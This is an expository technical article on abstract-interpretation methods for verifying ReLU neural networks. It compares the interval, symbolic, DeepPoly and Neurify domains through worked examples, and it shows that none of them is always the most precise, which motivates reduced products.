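# Reduced products of abstract domains for verifying ReLU neural networks

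## ReLU networks, the properties to be proved, and sound bounds

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Many verifiers compute bounds, which are lower and upper limits that enclose every value the network can produce on that region. If the bounds are too loose, they include bad values that the network never produces, and the verifier fails to prove a property that is true. How loose they are depends on the abstract domain, the family of set descriptions that the verifier propagates through the network (the simplest keeps one interval per neuron), and different domains are loose in different places. A reduced product runs several domains together and lets each use the others' results to tighten its own bounds. Mazzucato and Urban (2021), in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural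 Networks*, built such a product to check networks for bias. None of the three more elaborate domains they compared was always the most precise, and they argued that products should also help with other properties.

### The networks

A feed-forward network sends its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer applies an affine map: every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. In the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, an activation function follows. The networks here all use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. With weight matrices W and constant vectors b, a network f with n layers computes

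zᵢ = Wᵢ xᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and xᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) for i = 1, …, n − 1, and then f(x₀) = Wₙ xₙ₋₁ + bₙ.

A classifier has one output per class and usually picks the class with the largest output.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network computes a single affine function, so the full network consists of affine pieces. The number of pieces is a problem because it can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

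A very small network will serve as an example. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use one with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1

For the input (0.3, 0.4) the outputs are o₀ = 1.2 and o₁ = 0.4, so the network chooses class 0.

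### Three kinds of property

Nobody can write down a full specification for most networks, so verifiers prove partial properties. Albarghouthi remarks in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that we have no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, and that this is why using a network is attractive.

**Local robustness** says that small changes to one given input x do not change the decision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it for a distance δ in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate:

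for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

For the small network with x = (0.3, 0.4) and δ = 0.3, the region is the box with x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. The property requires o₀ > o₁ everywhere in it.

**A functional property** comes from what the network is for. It names a region φ of inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs, and requires f(x) ∈ ψ for every x ∈ φ. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Every network reads five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, and here the lowest score wins. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself; in that situation the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold. In the benchmark's numbers:

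if distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s and intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

The property leaves the angles free within their normal ranges. Local robustness has the same logical form, where φ is a box around one input and ψ is the set of outputs that give the same class. In practice, the two differ in the input region, which for ACAS Xu covers a whole class of flight situations.

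**Dependency fairness** says that the class does not depend on certain sensitive inputs, such as gender. If S is the set of sensitive inputs, then

for all x and x′ in the input space, if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside S, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Mazzucato and Urban illustrate it with a toy network of four ReLUs, whose two inputs range over [0, 1] and whose second input is sensitive. The network is biased. With the first input at 0.6 and the second at 0, the two outputs are about 0.93 and 1.65, so the network predicts the second class. If only the sensitive input changes, from 0 to 1, the outputs become about 0.64 and 0.51, and the network predicts the first class.

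*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) calls this property "causal fairness", while *FairQuant Certifying and Quantifying Fairness of Deep Neural Networks* calls it "individual fairness", a term that Mazzucato and Urban reserve for a different notion. The property compares two runs of the network, which makes it harder to prove with bounds. Output bounds prove it directly only where they show that a whole region falls into one class. Elsewhere, a verifier has to analyze the bounds further.

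### Abstraction, concretisation and soundness

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in the late 1970s as a general theory of how to approximate the behaviour of programs. It applies to networks because a network is a simple program without loops. Two maps connect sets of points with descriptions that a computer can store. The abstraction map α takes a set of points to a description that covers it. The concretisation map γ takes a description to the set of all points it covers. Applying α and then γ to a set X may add points but must never lose any, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

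An abstract domain describes a set of points compactly, but the description may include points outside the set. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) gives an example with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The interval domain describes them by the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, which contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. The zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope) in the example contains seven such points, and the general polyhedron contains five.

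To push a description through a layer, the domain needs an abstract transformer, a rule that computes the layer's effect on descriptions. If T is the layer's true effect on sets of points, the abstract transformer T♯ is sound when

T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T♯(a)) for every description a.

In words, the new description covers everything the layer can produce from the points the old one covered. Sound transformers compose, so an analysis that is sound at each layer is sound for the whole network. If the analysis starts from α(φ) and ends with the description a, then f(φ) ⊆ γ(a). If γ(a) also lies inside the acceptable set ψ, then so does every output the network can produce from φ, and the verifier returns "proved".

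If γ(a) is not contained in ψ, the points outside ψ may be real outputs or extra ones introduced by the approximation, and a does not distinguish them. The verifier can therefore answer "disproved" only if it has an actual input that violates the property. Gehr and colleagues' four points show how a true property can go unproved. The map y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ gives values between −1 and 2 there, so y₁ ≥ −2 is true. The best lower bound from the box is 2·0 − 3 = −3, so the interval analysis must answer "unknown". The zonotope gives the lower bound −2, which proves the property.

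Soundness also explains why combining domains is safe in principle. If two descriptions each cover every possible value, so does their intersection, as Singh and colleagues note for pairs of sound transformers. The intersection is also no larger than either description.

### Where bounds become loose

The simplest loss occurs without any ReLU. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and consider x − x, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest of the first, and the smallest from the largest:

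[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2].

The interval domain loses the fact that both intervals describe the same quantity. A domain that stores linear expressions keeps the symbol x, so the x terms cancel and the result is 0.

The same thing happens in the small network. Over the robustness box, interval arithmetic gives x₃ in [0.1, 1.3] and x₄ in [−0.7, 0.5]. Each interval is the tightest possible for its neuron, but together they allow the pair (x₃, x₄) = (1.3, 0.5). No input produces this pair, because x₃ = 1.3 forces x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7, and hence x₄ = −0.1. Zonotopes and polyhedra handle affine layers exactly because they keep linear relations, and an affine map of linear expressions gives linear expressions again.

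How precisely a ReLU can be approximated depends on the neuron's concrete bounds, the numbers l and u between which its input lies. If l ≥ 0 the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0 the output is zero; both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u the ReLU is unstable. Its graph over [l, u] has a corner at zero, which no single linear expression can match, so a domain built from linear bounds must enclose the graph in a larger region. The smallest convex region containing the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), called the triangle relaxation. Its area is −lu/2, so tightening l and u reduces the error, and may remove it by making the ReLU stable. Any remaining error passes into the next layer, where it widens the bounds and can make more ReLUs unstable.

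In the small network, x₃ is always positive, so only the ReLU on x₄ is unstable. Interval analysis bounds x₅ in [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ in [0, 0.5], which gives o₀ in [0.6, 2.3] and o₁ in [−1.3, 1.6]. These output intervals overlap, so they don't prove that o₀ > o₁. Singh and colleagues repeat the analysis with zonotopes and get a lower bound of 0.11 for o₀ − o₁, which proves robustness.

The interval bound is loose because of the x − x problem at the last step, where x₅ occurs in both outputs. Subtracting the formulas first gives o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆, for which intervals yield a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2. This also proves the property and is tighter than the zonotope's bound of 0.11. It is the exact minimum, which the network attains at the input (0.6, 0.7). The zonotope does worse here because its approximation of the unstable ReLU lets x₆ fall as low as −0.29, although a ReLU never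 returns a negative number, while the interval keeps the lower bound of 0. Even with two inputs and one unstable ReLU, each domain has information that the other lacks.

### Exact analysis, and what branch and bound adds

One could avoid approximation by treating the two states of each unstable ReLU separately. In the small network this takes two cases:

- If x₄ ≤ 0, then x₆ = 0 and the difference is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2.
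- If x₄ ≥ 0, then x₆ = x₁ − x₂ and the difference is 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂. Under the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ its minimum is 0.3, at (0.6, 0.6).

Each case is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. But n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

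Branch and bound is the usual compromise. The verifier first computes quick bounds for the whole problem and stops if they decide the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input, and computes new bounds for each half. Each split adds a constraint, so the bounds tend to tighten as splitting continues. For ReLU networks, this can turn a method that sometimes answers "unknown" into one that always decides given enough time, though in practice there is a time limit.

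The toy network from the fairness example illustrates input splitting. Mazzucato and Urban find that interval bounds over the whole square leave three of the four ReLUs unstable. Splitting the first input at 0.5 leaves only one unstable in the lower half, but still three in the upper half, which needs more work. Their verifier, Libra, splits the input space this way before passing the pieces to an exact analysis.

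How much splitting a real problem needs depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, splits on a ReLU only when other steps have failed to settle it. It proved property 1 of ACAS Xu for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. The researchers often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had fixed all the rest. The size of the region also matters. For one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at δ = 0.1.

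Those times are from 2017, and later tools are much faster. Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, verified each of the ACAS Xu benchmarks within an hour. Marabou also splits the input region and gives every neuron symbolic bounds (linear expressions in the inputs), which help it discard cases early. It includes several other improvements, so the speed-up cannot be attributed to better bounds alone.

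Urban and Miné point out that these "exact" solvers typically guarantee their answers for real-number arithmetic, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Reluplex also runs on rounded arithmetic, and although it monitors the accumulated error, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

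## How four abstract domains bound a ReLU network

Libra's first phase can run with any of four abstract domains: intervals, the symbolic domain, DeepPoly and Neurify. All four compute concrete bounds for every neuron and treat a stable ReLU as an affine function. They differ in what else they store and in what they replace an unstable ReLU with.

The toy network from the fairness example is small enough to work through by hand. Let a and b be its two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and write r for a neuron's value after the ReLU. With the weights that Mazzucato and Urban chose, the hidden layers are:

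- x₁₁ = −0.31a + 0.99b − 0.63 and x₁₂ = −1.25a − 0.64b + 1.88
- r₁₁ = ReLU(x₁₁) and r₁₂ = ReLU(x₁₂)
- x₂₁ = 0.40r₁₁ + 1.21r₁₂ and x₂₂ = 0.64r₁₁ + 0.69r₁₂ − 0.39

Over the unit square, x₁₁ ranges from −0.94 (at a = 1, b = 0) to 0.36 (at a = 0, b = 1), and x₁₂ ranges from −0.01 (at a = b = 1) to 1.88 (at a = b = 0). All four domains compute these ranges exactly because the first layer is affine and its inputs vary independently. Both ReLUs are unstable, although x₁₂ is negative only in a small region near the corner (1, 1).

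The domains start to disagree in the second layer. The true ranges there are about [0.014, 2.275] for x₂₁ and [−0.375, 0.907] for x₂₂.

### Intervals

The interval domain stores two numbers per neuron, l and u. For an affine neuron c + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the sign of each weight decides which bound of xⱼ to use:

l = c + Σ (max(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + min(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ)

u = c + Σ (max(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + min(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ)

A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so an unstable ReLU gives [0, u]. The interval domain loses the relation between neurons.

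In the toy network, r₁₁ has bounds [0, 0.36] and r₁₂ has bounds [0, 1.88]. The upper bound for x₂₁ is therefore 0.40·0.36 + 1.21·1.88 = 2.419, and the one for x₂₂ is 0.64·0.36 + 0.69·1.88 − 0.39 = 1.138. Both are too high, because r₁₁ reaches 0.36 only at b = 1 and r₁₂ reaches 1.88 only at b = 0. The lower bound is 0 for x₂₁, which is enough to make its ReLU stable, and −0.39 for x₂₂.

This is the cheapest of the four domains. It needs about two multiplications per weight, roughly the work of running the network twice.

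Intervals also make it simple to guard against the rounding errors that cause problems for exact solvers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron with the range [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. If the arithmetic rounds both ends to zero and the next weight is 1,000, the computed range is [0, 0] instead of the correct [0.00001, 0.00002]. The paper's verifier, ReluVal, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the result sound but makes the bounds slightly wider.

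### The symbolic domain

ReluVal reduces the loss between neurons by storing a lower and an upper linear expression for each neuron, both written in terms of the network's inputs. An affine layer combines these expressions with the sign rule above. The two expressions are identical and describe the neuron exactly until an unstable ReLU occurs. At an unstable ReLU, the lower expression becomes 0, and the upper one becomes the constant u unless it is positive over the whole region, in which case ReluVal keeps it. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting output range lies inside the one from plain intervals, and measured an 85.67% reduction in the estimation error.

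ReluVal reduces the remaining error by bisecting the input region. Cutting every input interval into N equal parts shrinks the excess width of the output range in proportion to 1/N, but produces Nᵈ boxes for d inputs. The tool therefore estimates how strongly each input influences the output and splits the most influential one first. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks that input's two end values instead of splitting it. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex.

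Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, put a variable where ReluVal puts constants, and this gives the symbolic domain that Libra uses. It stores l, u and one linear expression per neuron. The ReLU rule has three cases:

- if l ≥ 0, then r keeps the expression of x;
- if u ≤ 0, then r = 0;
- if l < 0 < u, then r = s, where s is a fresh variable with 0 ≤ s ≤ u.

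The expressions of later neurons contain inputs and fresh variables. An affine layer substitutes the expressions of the previous layer and collects terms, which loses no precision. The domain then evaluates the collected expression with interval arithmetic to get l and u.

The fresh variable s matters when the output of an unstable ReLU reaches a later neuron by two paths. Suppose one neuron computes s + a, another computes s − a, and a third subtracts the second from the first. In the symbolic domain, s cancels and leaves 2a. ReluVal has already replaced s with the constants 0 and u, so its bounds for the difference are 2a − u and 2a + u.

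An example by Yang and colleagues shows the gain and its limit. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x − y, and the output subtracts the second ReLU from the first. For x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], both ReLUs are stable, so the output simplifies to x + 4y. This gives the exact range [16, 22], while intervals give [14, 24]. If y is instead in [4.5, 5], x − y can take either sign, and a new variable s in [0, 1.5] replaces its ReLU. The output becomes 2x + 3y − s, which gives the range [20, 27]. Plain intervals give the same range, while the exact range is [21.5, 26].

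The same is true of the toy network. Its first layer has only unstable ReLUs, so x₂₁ = 0.40s₁ + 1.21s₂ and x₂₂ = 0.64s₁ + 0.69s₂ − 0.39, with s₁ in [0, 0.36] and s₂ in [0, 1.88]. No terms cancel, so the bounds equal those of the interval domain.

The symbolic domain does better one layer later. Mazzucato and Urban's output layer computes 0.26r₂₁ + 0.33r₂₂ + 0.45 for the first class and 1.42r₂₁ + 0.40r₂₂ − 0.45 for the second. An interval analysis that bounds the two scores separately and then subtracts them puts their difference in [−2.990, 1.904]. The symbolic domain subtracts the expressions before bounding them and gets [−1.985, 0.900]. This can't settle the class, because the network predicts both classes on the unit square.

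How much the symbolic domain gains in practice depends on how many ReLUs are stable. Yang and colleagues tested it on networks that classify MNIST images, which show handwritten digits in 784 pixels. Their perturbation was milder than the usual one: only pixels with a brightness of at least 1 − δ could change, and they could only become brighter. For one image and their largest fully connected network, with 1,800 hidden ReLUs, they counted how many ReLUs each analysis found to be stable:

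| δ | Intervals | Symbolic domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 469 | 1,773 |
| 0.4 | 271 | 741 |
| 0.6 | 177 | 263 |

Almost every ReLU keeps its expression at δ = 0.1, but at δ = 0.6 most become fresh variables and little of the advantage remains.

The output bounds can then be very loose. For a network with 600 hidden ReLUs at δ = 0.6, intervals gave bounds of [−1200, 1144] on the score for the digit 7, and the symbolic domain gave [−386, 366]. Planet, a solver that uses linear approximations of the ReLUs, gave [−14.5, −1.4].

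An expression in the symbolic domain can have one coefficient for every input and every earlier unstable ReLU, so the cost grows with depth and with the number of unstable ReLUs. On a network with 60 hidden ReLUs, Yang and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds for intervals and 12.9 for the symbolic domain. With 1,800 hidden ReLUs, the times were 112 and 643 seconds. On the larger network, the symbolic domain proved robustness up to δ = 0.3 for the one image in this comparison, while intervals did not prove it at any tested value of δ.

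### DeepPoly

A fresh variable between 0 and u has no connection to the ReLU's input, whereas DeepPoly keeps part of that connection. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which gives every neuron one lower and one upper linear expression in earlier neurons, together with the numbers l and u. An affine neuron needs no approximation at this point because both expressions are its formula in terms of the previous layer.

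For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

r ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The triangle has two lower edges, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them. With r ≥ 0 the enclosed region has the area u(u − l)/2, and with r ≥ x it has the area −l(u − l)/2. The domain picks the smaller region, which gives the rule

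r ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l, and r ≥ x otherwise.

With the choice r ≥ x, the stored concrete lower bound is l, which is negative, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. Singh and colleagues explain that storing 0 instead would break the domain's invariant that the box formed by the concrete bounds must contain every point the linear expressions allow, since r ≥ x allows negative values.

Discarding the second lower edge keeps the analysis small. If every unstable ReLU had two lower bounds, a neuron that sums p of them with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, one for each combination. With one lower and one upper expression per variable, a network with n variables needs at most 2n linear constraints.

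The numbers l and u of an affine neuron come from **back-substitution**. The procedure starts from the neuron's formula in terms of the previous layer. To find a lower bound, it replaces every earlier neuron that has a positive coefficient with that neuron's lower expression, and every one that has a negative coefficient with its upper expression. In symbols, an expression c + Σ wⱼxⱼ becomes

c + Σ (max(wⱼ, 0)·lowerⱼ + min(wⱼ, 0)·upperⱼ).

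DeepPoly collects terms and repeats the step, layer by layer, until only network inputs remain, then inserts the input ranges. For an upper bound, it swaps the roles of the two expressions.

In the toy network, x₁₁ has l = −0.94 and u = 0.36. Here u ≤ −l, so the relaxation is

0 ≤ r₁₁ ≤ 0.277(x₁₁ + 0.94).

For x₁₂, with l = −0.01 and u = 1.88, the rule picks the other lower bound:

x₁₂ ≤ r₁₂ ≤ 0.995(x₁₂ + 0.01).

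Back-substitution of the upper bounds into x₂₁ = 0.40r₁₁ + 1.21r₁₂ gives, after rounding,

x₂₁ ≤ 0.111(x₁₁ + 0.94) + 1.204(x₁₂ + 0.01) = 2.309 − 1.539a − 0.661b.

The maximum is 2.309, at a = b = 0. If DeepPoly had stopped one layer earlier and substituted the largest values of r₁₁ and r₁₂, the bound would have been 2.419, the same as with intervals. Going back to the inputs tightens the bound because increasing b raises x₁₁ and lowers x₁₂, and the two effects partly cancel.

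The lower bound is less successful. Substitution gives x₂₁ ≥ 0.40·0 + 1.21x₁₂, which falls to −0.012 at a = b = 1. This happens because the area rule, applied to x₁₂ alone, selects r₁₂ ≥ x₁₂, which gives a region of area about 0.009, against 1.78 for r₁₂ ≥ 0. With r₁₂ ≥ 0, the lower bound of x₂₁ would have been 0 and its ReLU would have been stable. For x₂₂, the same steps give [−0.397, 0.962].

Back-substitution can also compare outputs. In a worked example, Singh and colleagues find the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2] for two scores. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [−1, 5.5], which doesn't show which score is larger. They then add an affine neuron that computes the first score minus the second. Back-substitution for this neuron gives [1, 4], so the first score is always larger.

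Because l and u appear in the ReLU rule, DeepPoly's result depends on how tight they are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] in which the property y₂ − y₁ > 0 is true. One ReLU is unstable, with the input range [−2, 2], and DeepPoly's lower bound for y₂ − y₁ is −0.5. They assume that the property fails and use linear programming to find which inputs could violate it. Under this assumption, the unstable neuron's range narrows to [−1/3, 1]. A second run of DeepPoly, with the same rules but the narrower ranges, gives a lower bound of 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property.

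Back-substitution takes most of the computation. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, it takes on the order of n²L operations per neuron, or about n³L² in total. The ReLU step takes very little computation once l and u are available. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them in parallel. A user can also save time by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer or completing it for only some neurons, but this gives looser bounds.

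### Neurify

Neurify is a later verifier from the group that built ReluVal, and Libra borrows its way of bounding ReLUs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this part symbolic linear relaxation. As in ReluVal, each neuron has a lower and an upper expression in the network's inputs, which we can write as low and up, and an affine layer combines them by the sign rule. At an unstable ReLU, however, the expressions don't collapse into constants. If both are the same expression x with the range [l, u], as in the first layer that has unstable ReLUs, the rule is

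u/(u − l) · x ≤ r ≤ u/(u − l) · (x − l).

The upper line is DeepPoly's. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin.

In deeper layers low and up differ, and Neurify computes a separate range for each: [l_low, u_low] for the values of the lower expression and [l_up, u_up] for those of the upper one. It therefore stores four numbers per neuron where DeepPoly stores two. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so ReLU(low) ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(up), and it is sound to relax each side on its own:

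- low becomes u_low/(u_low − l_low) · low if l_low < 0 < u_low. It stays as it is if l_low ≥ 0 and becomes 0 if u_low ≤ 0.
- up becomes u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (up − l_up) if l_up < 0 < u_up. It stays as it is if l_up ≥ 0 and becomes 0 if u_up ≤ 0.

The appendix of the Neurify paper lists the combinations for an unstable neuron as four cases but prints the same conditions for two of them. The conditions above follow from the formulas and agree with Mazzucato and Urban's description.

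Wang and colleagues prove that their relaxation is the tightest possible in the sense that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum distance from the ReLU. An upper line y = kx + m is at distance m from the ReLU at x = 0. It is at or above the ReLU at both ends of the range only if ku + m ≥ u and kl + m ≥ 0, which together imply m ≥ −ul/(u − l). Neurify's upper line attains this minimum. Its lower line has the same maximum distance, which it reaches at both ends of the range.

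DeepPoly minimises area, so it and Neurify can bound the same neuron differently. For x₁₁, the lower bound is off by at most 0.36 in DeepPoly and 0.26 in Neurify, but DeepPoly's region has the smaller area, 0.234 compared with 0.338. The triangle relaxation has an area of 0.169. Neurify's lower line also falls below zero, here to −0.26. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the relaxed set is therefore not a subset of the range [0, u] that ReluVal would use.

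For the toy network, Neurify's expressions for the second layer are, after rounding:

- 2.193 − 1.539a − 0.661b ≤ x₂₁ ≤ 2.309 − 1.539a − 0.661b
- 0.789 − 0.913a − 0.264b ≤ x₂₂ ≤ 0.962 − 0.913a − 0.264b

Neurify's lower expression for x₂₁ has a minimum of −0.0065, at a = b = 1. DeepPoly's minimum is at the same corner and is −0.012. The difference arises because x₁₁ is 0.05 at that corner, and Neurify's lower bound for r₁₁ is 0.277 times this value, while DeepPoly's is 0 everywhere. The same effect raises the lower bound of x₂₂ to −0.388, slightly above the interval bound of −0.39.

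Neurify uses the separate ranges at the next ReLU. For x₂₁, the lower expression lies in [−0.0065, 2.193] and the upper one in [0.110, 2.309]. The neuron counts as unstable, but the upper expression is always positive, so it passes through the ReLU unchanged. For x₂₂, the ranges are [−0.388, 0.789] and [−0.215, 0.962]. Both cross zero, so Neurify relaxes the lower expression with slope 0.670 and the upper one with slope 0.818. A single range of [−0.388, 0.962] would give both a slope of 0.713 and a maximum error of 0.277. With separate ranges, the maximum error is 0.260 for the lower expression and 0.175 for the upper one.

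Like ReluVal, Neurify writes each neuron's bounds in terms of the network's inputs as it moves forward through the layers. If the same unstable ReLU reaches a later neuron by two paths, its lower and upper expressions have already been substituted into the sums, so the terms from the two paths can no longer cancel. DeepPoly's back-substitution lets them cancel because it collects terms at each layer before applying the relaxation.

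The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs, because each neuron has two expressions, each with a constant and one coefficient per input. An expression has six numbers for ACAS Xu and 785 for an MNIST image. A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons takes on the order of n² multiplications per input. Wang and colleagues found in their first experiments that matrix multiplication largely determined the running time, and they used an optimised library for it.

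They report that the relaxation removes on average 59.64% more of the estimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. In a separate test with 100 images on three MNIST networks, they compared it with what they call naive interval arithmetic. The relaxation reduced the average width of the output ranges by slightly more than half on each network (from 111.87 to 52.22 on the smallest).

Neurify's 20-fold speed-up over ReluVal on ACAS Xu is weaker evidence about its domain, because the full tool also splits on unstable ReLUs and calls a linear solver, and Libra's domain does neither. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that measures the domain more fairly, in which they added only the new relaxation to ReluVal and kept its input bisection. This version settled 15% more MNIST cases on average than the original ReluVal. Splitting also helps the full tool decide more cases. On a convolutional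 MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, when each pixel could change by up to 5, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and the full tool left 12.

### The second layer of the toy network

The bounds for the second layer, rounded to three decimals except where the value is very small, are:

| Domain | x₂₁ | x₂₂ | Unstable ReLUs (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2.419] | [−0.390, 1.138] | 3 |
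| Symbolic domain | [0, 2.419] | [−0.390, 1.138] | 3 |
| DeepPoly | [−0.012, 2.309] | [−0.397, 0.962] | 4 |
| Neurify | [−0.0065, 2.309] | [−0.388, 0.962] | 4 |
| True range | [0.014, 2.275] | [−0.375, 0.907] | 3 |

DeepPoly and Neurify have the same upper bounds because they use the same upper line for each unstable ReLU in the first layer. These bounds are much closer to the true maxima than those of the other two domains. For x₂₂, they exceed the true maximum by 0.055, compared with 0.230 for intervals.

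The four domains give nearly equal lower bounds for x₂₁, but the small differences determine whether they relax its ReLU. The true minimum of x₂₁ is positive, so the ReLU is always active. Intervals and the symbolic domain prove this with a lower bound of exactly 0. The DeepPoly and Neurify bounds fall below 0 by about a hundredth or less, so both domains relax the ReLU unnecessarily.

This affects Libra's analysis because Libra stops splitting a region only when the number of unstable ReLUs is within a chosen limit. With a limit of three, Libra can pass on the whole unit square without splitting it if it uses intervals or the symbolic domain. With DeepPoly or Neurify, it finds four unstable ReLUs and has to split the square first.

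## Why none of these domains is always the most precise

No domain had the best bounds throughout the toy network's second layer. In Mazzucato and Urban's experiments, each of the three domains let Libra analyze the largest share of the input space in at least one setting. That share also depends on how Libra splits the space, so it is only indirect evidence about the bounds. A single neuron is enough to prove that none of the domains is always the most precise.

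### A proof with one neuron

Let x be the value of a neuron before its ReLU, with the range [−1, 2], and let r = ReLU(x). The ReLU is unstable, and the three domains replace it with different constraints:

- symbolic domain: 0 ≤ r ≤ 2, with no link to x
- DeepPoly: x ≤ r ≤ (2/3)(x + 1), because u = 2 is larger than −l = 1
- Neurify: (2/3)x ≤ r ≤ (2/3)(x + 1)

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the true minimum of r is 0. The symbolic domain gives exactly 0. DeepPoly's only lower bound is r ≥ x, which falls to −1 at x = −1, and Neurify's lower line falls to −2/3 at the same point.

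The difference x − r equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true maximum is 0. An upper bound on x − r requires a lower bound on r. DeepPoly's r ≥ x gives x − r ≤ 0, which is exact. Neurify's r ≥ (2/3)x gives x − r ≤ x/3, which can reach 2/3. The symbolic domain lets x and r vary independently, so it combines x = 2 with r = 0 and gets 2, even though r must be 2 when x = 2.

The expression r − 2x/3 equals x/3 for positive x and −2x/3 for negative x, so its true minimum is again 0. Neurify's lower line for r is 2x/3, which gives a bound of exactly 0. DeepPoly's lower line is x, which gives x − 2x/3 = x/3, and this falls to −1/3 at x = −1. The symbolic domain combines r = 0 with x = 2 and gets −4/3.

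The last two quantities need x itself, but a feed-forward network passes only the outputs of ReLUs to the next layer. A second neuron in the same layer can carry x forward. If it computes x + 1, its range is [0, 3], so it is always active and its ReLU returns t = x + 1 unchanged. All three domains keep this expression exactly. The next layer can then compute all three quantities as ordinary affine neurons:

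- y₁ = r
- y₂ = t − r − 1 = x − r
- y₃ = r − (2/3)t + 2/3 = r − 2x/3

Working out both ends of each range in the same way gives the following bounds:

| Domain | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic domain | [0, 2] | [−3, 2] | [−4/3, 8/3] |
| DeepPoly | [−1, 2] | [−1, 0] | [−1/3, 2/3] |
| Neurify | [−2/3, 2] | [−1, 2/3] | [0, 2/3] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | [0, 2/3] |

Each domain is exact for one neuron and strictly looser than the best domain for the other two neurons. So for any two of the domains, each is tighter than the other on some neuron. Plain intervals give the same results as the symbolic domain here because no terms cancel.

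The differences also affect the next step of the analysis. The ReLUs on y₁ and y₃ are always active and the one on y₂ is always inactive, but the symbolic domain proves this only for y₁, DeepPoly only for y₂ and Neurify only for y₃. Each domain therefore treats the other two stable ReLUs as unstable.

The errors can become large in a wide layer. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of 100 ReLUs whose inputs vary independently over [−1, 2]. The true minimum of the sum is 0, which is also the symbolic domain's lower bound. Neurify's lower bound is about −67, and DeepPoly's is −100.

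### One lower bound for every later use

All three results come from the lower bound on r. Singh and colleagues point out that r ≥ λx is sound for every λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses either λ = 0 or λ = 1, Neurify uses λ = u/(u − l) = 2/3 for this neuron, and the symbolic domain's lower bound is the constant 0, which is the same as λ = 0. The domains also differ in their upper bounds on r, but those don't affect the three quantities.

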